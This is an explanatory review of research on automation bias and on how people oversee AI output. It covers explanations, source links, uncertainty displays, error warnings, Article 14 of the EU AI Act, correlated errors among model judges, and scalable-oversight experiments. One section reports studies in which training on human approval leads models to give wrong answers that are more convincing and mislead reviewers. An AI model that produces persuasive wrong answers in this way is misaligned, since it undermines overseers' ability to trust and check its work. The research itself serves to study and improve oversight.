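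odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

A language model can usually write a convincing explanation whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. A reviewer who was 80% sure an answer was right should be 81% sure after reading such an explanation. If only 10% of the wrong answers came with one, the reviewer should be 97% sure. The length of the explanation matters only if it changes these percentages.

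Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one of these studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps showing which areas the AI had based its assessment on. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

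Changing the amount of detail in explanations has not solved the problem. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the least detailed explanations were the most misleading when the AI's recommendation was wrong. In a study of personnel selection, complex explanations took more mental effort and made the information harder to process. Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI systems performed together.

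### Explanations that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these results occur because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

If an AI system reports only that there is a way through a maze, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Now suppose a system rates a film review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced the rating. The highlighting describes how the system reached its answer, but even a perfectly faithful account of its reasoning would not show whether the answer is right, so the person still has to read the review.

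Even the maze path can only be used to confirm that the maze has a solution. If the path crosses a wall, the maze may still have a valid one.

Fok and Weld judge explanations by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This standard is demanding for good reason. If a system is right 80% of the time and people alone are right 60% of the time, anything that makes people agree with the system more often will raise their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation. Explanations could therefore appear to improve people's judgement in an experiment when they had only made people more compliant.

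They applied this standard to published experiments, counting each task separately.

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Tasks | Tasks with complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

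The split may look neater than it is because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were known, and could have called an explanation verifiable because it helped. It also rests on only five successes. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how hard the explanation is to check. One of the five successes came from experiments that did this.

### Mazes and the effort of checking

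Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort against the benefits, though not necessarily consciously, when deciding whether to check an answer. They can accept the answer, do the task themselves or verify what the AI has done. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so explanations gave people little reason to stop accepting answers.

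Participants in the new experiments had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Whenever its suggestion was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze, and whether it showed the AI's path as a highlighted line | The line reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
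| 2 | Highlighted line or written directions ("left, up, right…") | Less overreliance with the line |
| 3 | How clearly the line showed that it had crossed a wall | No overreliance when the line changed colour at the wall |
| 4 | Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less overreliance with the higher payment |
| 5 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People valued explanations more in harder mazes and when they were easier to follow |

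The second study is the best evidence for the cost-benefit account. The written directions described the same kind of path as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. With the written directions, people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation, because the directions took too much work to use.

The fourth study supports the other half of the account. The AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of the mazes, so catching every error would have earned a participant on average about a quarter of a cent more per maze at the low rate and 12 cents more at the high rate. The bonus in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues had no such effect, and it went only to the most accurate tenth of participants.

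The account did not predict every result. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted line to reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear difference. The total of 731 participants is correct, but the second and third studies reused data from earlier ones, and the third study's finding of no overreliance comes from a group of 15 people.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers made sure the explanation of every wrong answer contained a visible error, such as a path through a wall. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such error. The experiments therefore show what people do when they have a reliable check that takes little effort, but they do not provide such a check for a diagnosis or a legal memo.

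In the cost-benefit account, cognitive forcing and good explanations both make checking an answer more attractive compared with accepting it. Forcing makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, and a good explanation makes the answer easier to check. The account also helps reconcile Romeo and Conti's point that forcing works by demanding more thought with Vasconcelos and colleagues' recommendation of explanations that demand less.

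### Sources that few people open

A link to a source is the nearest equivalent of the highlighted path for factual answers from a language model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested whether people use such links well. The research began with 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions in June 2024.

ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine of them. Their average confidence in these nine wrong answers was 6.2 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the right answers they accepted. They then saw examples of follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources, and could question ChatGPT further. Their final answer changed in only three of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Some participants said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

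Checking sources was more useful than asking again. When ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times and accepted the wrong one four times. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant believed its answer until they found the mistake by checking the sources. These numbers are small, and people who check sources may also be more careful in other ways.

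*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a larger, preregistered experiment with prepared answers to yes-or-no questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, sources or both. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were present or when the explanation contradicted itself.

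Contradictions help because they give people a specific reason to investigate. In the first study, ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, and the participant who noticed this then verified each fact and reached the right answer.

In ordinary use, most people don't seem to open the links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often users of several chatbots looked at references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems with less accurate references. Unopened links may make an answer look well supported even though nobody has checked it.

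Some links also fail as evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research showing that chatbots can misrepresent a source or invent one. Even when a link is genuine, if it leads to a sixty-page report, the reviewer still has to find the relevant passage.

Showing the relevant passage removes some of that work. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers about documents: the full document, passages that a simple search program had picked out of it, and a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged the answers about as well as those with the full document, and faster. People with the model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

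The passages and the explanation were both short, so reading time alone cannot account for the difference. A passage from the document is evidence about the answer, while the explanation is another output that needs checking. Passages can still mislead by omission, for example if the search program finds a sentence that supports the answer but misses a qualification ten pages later.

Showing only part of a solution seems to help less than showing all of it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw part of an AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution. This makes sense if people are looking for the faulty step, because a partial solution may leave that step out. For example, if a proposed maze path runs through a wall, seeing half of the path doesn't help when the wall is in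 the other half.

### Marking what the system is unsure of

A system could also direct the reviewer's effort by marking the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same language-model answers, four right and four wrong, and could open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the rest saw one of three uncertainty displays.

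| Display | Effect compared with no display |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | People were less confident in their own answers |
| A score for each step of the argument | People were less confident and did less outside checking |
| Red shading on uncertain words | People agreed with the AI more often |

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so people who agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, would gain on some questions what they lost on others.

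The shading may have misled people because it measured the probability of each word rather than the accuracy of the claim. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the display subtracted this from one, so a word with a probability of 0.7 had an uncertainty of 30%. But if "doctor" and "physician" are about equally likely, each will get a middling probability even if the model's likely answers all agree on the fact. A model may also give a high probability to every word of a common misconception. Readers who assume the shading marks errors could easily conclude that unshaded text is correct.

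The scores for each step had a different drawback. They appeared in a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, and people who had this diagram searched the web and opened links less. In cost-benefit terms, it took them less effort to feel that they had checked the answer. But the scores came from the same model that wrote the answer, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

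Villavicencio and colleagues used a different method of calculation and a different picture for each display, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the differences. They also deliberately kept the scores as unreliable as those of current systems. A display whose scores were low mainly on wrong answers might work much better.

Plain words can convey doubt too, but their effect depends on the phrasing. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective.

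Developers' guidelines for their models address the same problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 editions, asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It ranks confident answers above hedged ones when they are right, and below them when they are wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight, because Claude works so quickly. These documents state what the companies want, and tests are needed to establish how far the models comply.

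### Warning people about errors

A general warning is the easiest addition, since the designer doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed pictures of invented tissue samples by deciding whether each contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI suggested answers for the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

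The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and group | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told that 80% of suggestions are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told that 20% of suggestions are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
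| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: same general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings work, but in the third, people who worked with the AI made almost as many mistakes with the warning as without it. Following the AI raised the error rate on these samples by about 31 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by three points.

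Two of Vicente and Matute's conclusions are stronger than their results support. They recommend emphasising the risk of error instead of accuracy, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. At that stage, the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that never had the AI, and the warned group did not. But an effect of the warning would show up as a difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

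The first experiment also suggests why warnings can fail. Participants who had received no information estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, fairly close to the true 17%, yet they made the most mistakes. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong didn't stop them from following it when it was wrong. None of the three experiments tested a warning that named the kind of sample the AI misjudged, which would have let people know which samples to check.

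The warnings at least seem to have done little harm. In the first experiment, the groups made similar numbers of mistakes on samples where the AI was right, but most of those samples were easy, so participants hardly needed the AI. On a harder task, the same warning could lead people to reject good advice.

A warning about a particular message can work better than a briefing beforehand. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, timely warnings helped people resist a manipulative chatbot, but explaining its tactics in advance had no significant effect. This result may not apply to spotting factual errors, which is a different task from resisting manipulation. Timely warnings also require a program that can detect the problem. Frequent warnings become less effective as people get used to them, though changing their appearance can slow this.

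### Training and practice on failures

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that a machine can fail with also letting them see it fail. The 24 participants ran a simulated process-control plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, one group only heard that the aid could make mistakes, while the other also experienced some. The second group later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses.

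This is encouraging because the researchers recorded what people looked at rather than relying on their accounts. But more checking doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors, and 24 participants are too few to show how many wrong recommendations such training would stop people from following.

The order in which people see a system's successes and failures also affects how much they rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Practice that consists only of failures could replace overreliance with underreliance. In a fairer exercise, people would see a mix of right and wrong outputs from the system they will actually use, and learn afterwards which were which.

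General knowledge about AI is less certain to help. In a study of 9,000 people who classified aircraft, also described by Romeo and Conti, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most came closest to appropriate reliance. The study did not train anyone, so other differences between these groups may explain the result. But a short introductory course could conceivably move staff from avoiding AI to trusting it too much. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had received 20 hours of AI training, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

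Information about possible errors can still prompt people to check. Among 93 people who used an AI system to select job candidates, those who knew it might make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Emphasising their responsibility for the result had no significant effect on how much they checked. Feeling responsible may make people want to be right, but they also need to know what to check and have time to check it.

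### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. They must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

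These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

A supplier might try to meet the awareness requirement with an on-screen notice, but Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that it could have anywhere from a moderate effect to almost none. Article 14's requirements on interpreting and overriding output could help more if suppliers respond by showing the evidence behind a recommendation and making the recommendation easy to reject. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Vicente and Matute note that current law does not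 define adequate supervision.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Both people start with the match that the system has proposed, so their checks are not independent of the system. If they see only the two photographs side by side, both are making a primed check. Picking the person out of several similar faces, without knowing which one the system had chosen, would be harder but more informative.

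## Using another model as the checker

Having two people verify every output is expensive, so many organisations will be tempted to have a second language model check the first one's work. The second model can read each output in full within seconds, but it adds independence only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. The person who makes the final decision still has to use its verdict well.

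### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors who had all received training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, as in their earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

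The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, a numerical rating of each recommendation averaged from the ratings of three language models, and a traffic light based on that average. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the treatment group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

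Every doctor in the treatment group saw all of these cues, so the trial cannot show which of them worked. The benchmark figure alone may have made the doctors more careful, as general warnings sometimes do. A coloured light might also have prompted a second look even if the researchers had chosen the colours at random. To separate these effects, a trial would need groups that saw only the benchmark figure, only the ratings, or only a randomly coloured light.

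The check was also not fully independent. According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the three language models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also given the advice. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors into GPT-5.1's advice. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and would be more likely to approve of them. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the light would work on ChatGPT's natural errors.

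The paper is a preprint posted on medRxiv in June 2026. Its result is an average over all six cases. If the cues made no difference on the three cases with correct advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. But a needless red light may have lowered the doctors' scores when the advice was correct, and that loss would matter more at work, where most advice is presumably right.

### Models that fail on the same items

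Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models err together when judging which of two answers is better. The judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On 400 pairs of answers, these judges agreed with the dataset's label 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for joint misses, a second judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 8% if their mistakes were unrelated.

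Statisticians can express such a correlation as the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the three judges, this is 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4. The next table compares them with other groups, some of which include open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight judges here were small and much less accurate.

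| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Greater independence didn't always mean greater accuracy. All eleven judges together had the highest effective number, but the three strongest were more accurate. Adding the five weak judges to the six strong ones did seem to raise accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, some of that gain may be because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and six judges can tie while eleven cannot.

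Mistakes in the dataset may also explain some of the correlation. Suppose each judge is really wrong on 4% of pairs, independently of the others, and 4% of the dataset's labels are wrong. The judges would then appear to be wrong together on most of the mislabelled pairs, and their errors would seem to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels, but on the weaker judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter.

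Models can agree unanimously and still be wrong, because they can share the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one passage implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

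Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. When two of the 71 models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%, though some agreement above that is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend.

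Even a different kind of machine judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models" from two other vendors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The cause could be shared training, or simply a grading convention that nobody had written down for either kind of judge.

Kim and colleagues also showed that a judge model marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also marks right answers as wrong when it would have got them wrong, so it underrates stronger models. An organisation that uses a cheap model to check a better one should therefore expect needless rejections as well as missed errors.

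A second model can still be useful. If it repeats 60% of the first model's mistakes, it avoids the other 40%, which may be well worth the small cost. To measure the share of repeated mistakes for its own models, an organisation needs outputs with known errors, preferably ones the first model made naturally rather than planted ones.

### Tests and critiques that share a misreading

A checker can also miss an error because it lacks the information needed to find it. If the manager gives a second model only the sales report, the model can check the percentage but little else. To check the rest, it also needs the manager's original question and the company's accounts.

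The same thing can happen when one model writes both a program and its tests. Suppose a shop charges £5 for each parcel, but the model takes the request to mean £5 for each order. It writes a program that charges £5 for an order sent in two parcels, and then a test that expects £5, so the program passes even though it should have charged £10.

The test would catch a slip that made the program charge £50. But it compares the program with the model's understanding of the task, and the error is in that understanding. Someone who had worked out from the shop's price list that the order should cost £10 would have caught the error.

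A second model could write the tests from the request without seeing the program, but it may misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the first model. The person who made the request can better settle what it meant by checking the expected charge in a few tests.

### How people use a model's critique

A model asked for criticism will usually supply some. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models that reviewed flawed claims always raised some concern. One of the researchers read 100 of these reviews, covering five models and three subjects, and judged that 44 identified the actual flaw while the rest raised other concerns. If a model criticises everything, the fact that it raised a concern is no evidence that the output is wrong. The person checking the output therefore has to check the content of the critique as well.

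A critique can also anchor the people who read it. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. People who read the same critique will naturally agree more, and a trial on one paper is weak evidence. But an editor who saw only the four similar scores could easily mistake them for four independent opinions.

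False alarms are common even when the task is simple. In *ACT as Human* (2025), models looked for wrong labels in image collections and wrongly flagged about 5–15% of each collection. Using a different model as the checker made only a modest difference. In a collection of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms when it checked its own labels, compared with 2,692 for the best alternative model.

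Reviewers cannot always recognise a model's bad criticism at a glance. In *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), a model criticised plans for tables comparing research papers, and a researcher examined 25 critiques. Five contained factual errors, and another five relied on reasoning that seemed sound at first but failed on closer inspection.

#### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

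People can still benefit from a model's help if it gives them something to check. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. A separate AI checker, which searched the web, was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The majority view of people working without help was right on 80.6%.

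However, on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was low, people were right on 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using people's answers for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of help on these difficult sentences. People relied on the checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This result agrees with the earlier finding that people judged answers better from passages of a document than from a model's explanation.

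As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A single short session could therefore mislead an organisation about what will help its experienced reviewers.

Two details make the combined result less impressive. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold because it gave some of the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The published percentages also imply that the checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was high, so nobody would review them.

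#### An earlier critic for code

OpenAI tested model-written critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Its CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults, caught more planted bugs than paid programmers who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Programmers who started from its comments wrote more complete critiques than those who worked alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

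The programmers often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. This may be because the comments left little to add, or because the programmers treated the critique as the full list of things to consider, much as the pilots treated a finished route. Reviewers who do this can delete a false criticism and still miss a problem that the critique left out.

### Training on human approval

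McAleese and colleagues also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. Raters' mistakes can affect a model's later answers because developers use the ratings to train it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. If raters approve some wrong answers because they are convincing, the model becomes more likely to give convincing wrong answers.

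As a simplified example, suppose a model writes 200 answers, half of them wrong, and a developer trains it to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as raters approved them.

| Kind of answer | Written | Share approved | Number approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Wrong but convincing | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Visibly wrong | 50 | 10% | 5 |

The new model gets 67% of its answers right, up from 50%. But 89% of its wrong answers are convincing, also up from 50%, so the same raters would approve 72% of its wrong answers instead of 45%. On questions that the model cannot answer correctly, there are no right answers to reinforce, so training can only replace visibly wrong answers with convincing ones. All of this can happen without the model aiming to deceive people.

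In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained on human approval, its wrong answers persuaded people more often, although it had not become better at the tasks. The people had limited time to check each answer, as many reviewers do.

Replacing the human raters with a panel of models would not necessarily solve the problem, because errors that the models share can survive a vote. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the correct labels in examples that a panel had approved, then trained small models on them. When they reversed at least 20%, the models preferred the better answer less strongly, but any change in how often they preferred it was too small to establish. The experiment shows that a panel's agreement does not filter out all bad training data. It did not test whether the models' wrong answers became more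 convincing.

### Judges who already know the answer

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways for people to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Their experiments usually ask a person to judge a model's answer with some form of help, such as a debate between two models. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AAAI conference on AI, points out that in practice judges may see the output before or while they evaluate it. Even if they don't, they may be able to predict it. Someone deciding whether a powerful model is safe, for example, can guess that the model will claim to be safe.

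In one experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their estimates. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate.

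When the model was wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after their research than before it, although the research should have exposed some of the model's mistakes. Their written explanations suggest this was because many had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and counted that as support. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when a person doesn't know the subject well enough to recognise one.

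Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which the same model had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, which was not a significant difference. The model was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have done about as well without any research. When the model was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the lines of research it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

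Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered questions better than people alone or the model alone. In one of its two tasks, a test of factual knowledge, people who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the evidence is indirect.

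That strategy can produce a high score without any real evaluation. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the other 60. By accepting the model's answers to those 60, the person gets 82 right, 12 more than the model. But they also accept all 18 of its wrong answers to those questions. As people use models for harder work, they will know fewer of the answers themselves, and their advantage over the model will shrink.

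An experiment on oversight therefore needs to compare its method with always agreeing with the model. In many earlier experiments, researchers assigned the model to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score only 50%. A method that makes judges right 75% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong, looks like a success there. But if the model is right 90% of the time, the same method still scores 75%, which is worse than the 90% a judge would get by always agreeing.

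Recchia and colleagues recommend that the comparison group see the model's ordinary answer without further help. They also suggest showing judges the model's answer before testing a method, to find out whether the method still works on people already inclined to believe the answer.
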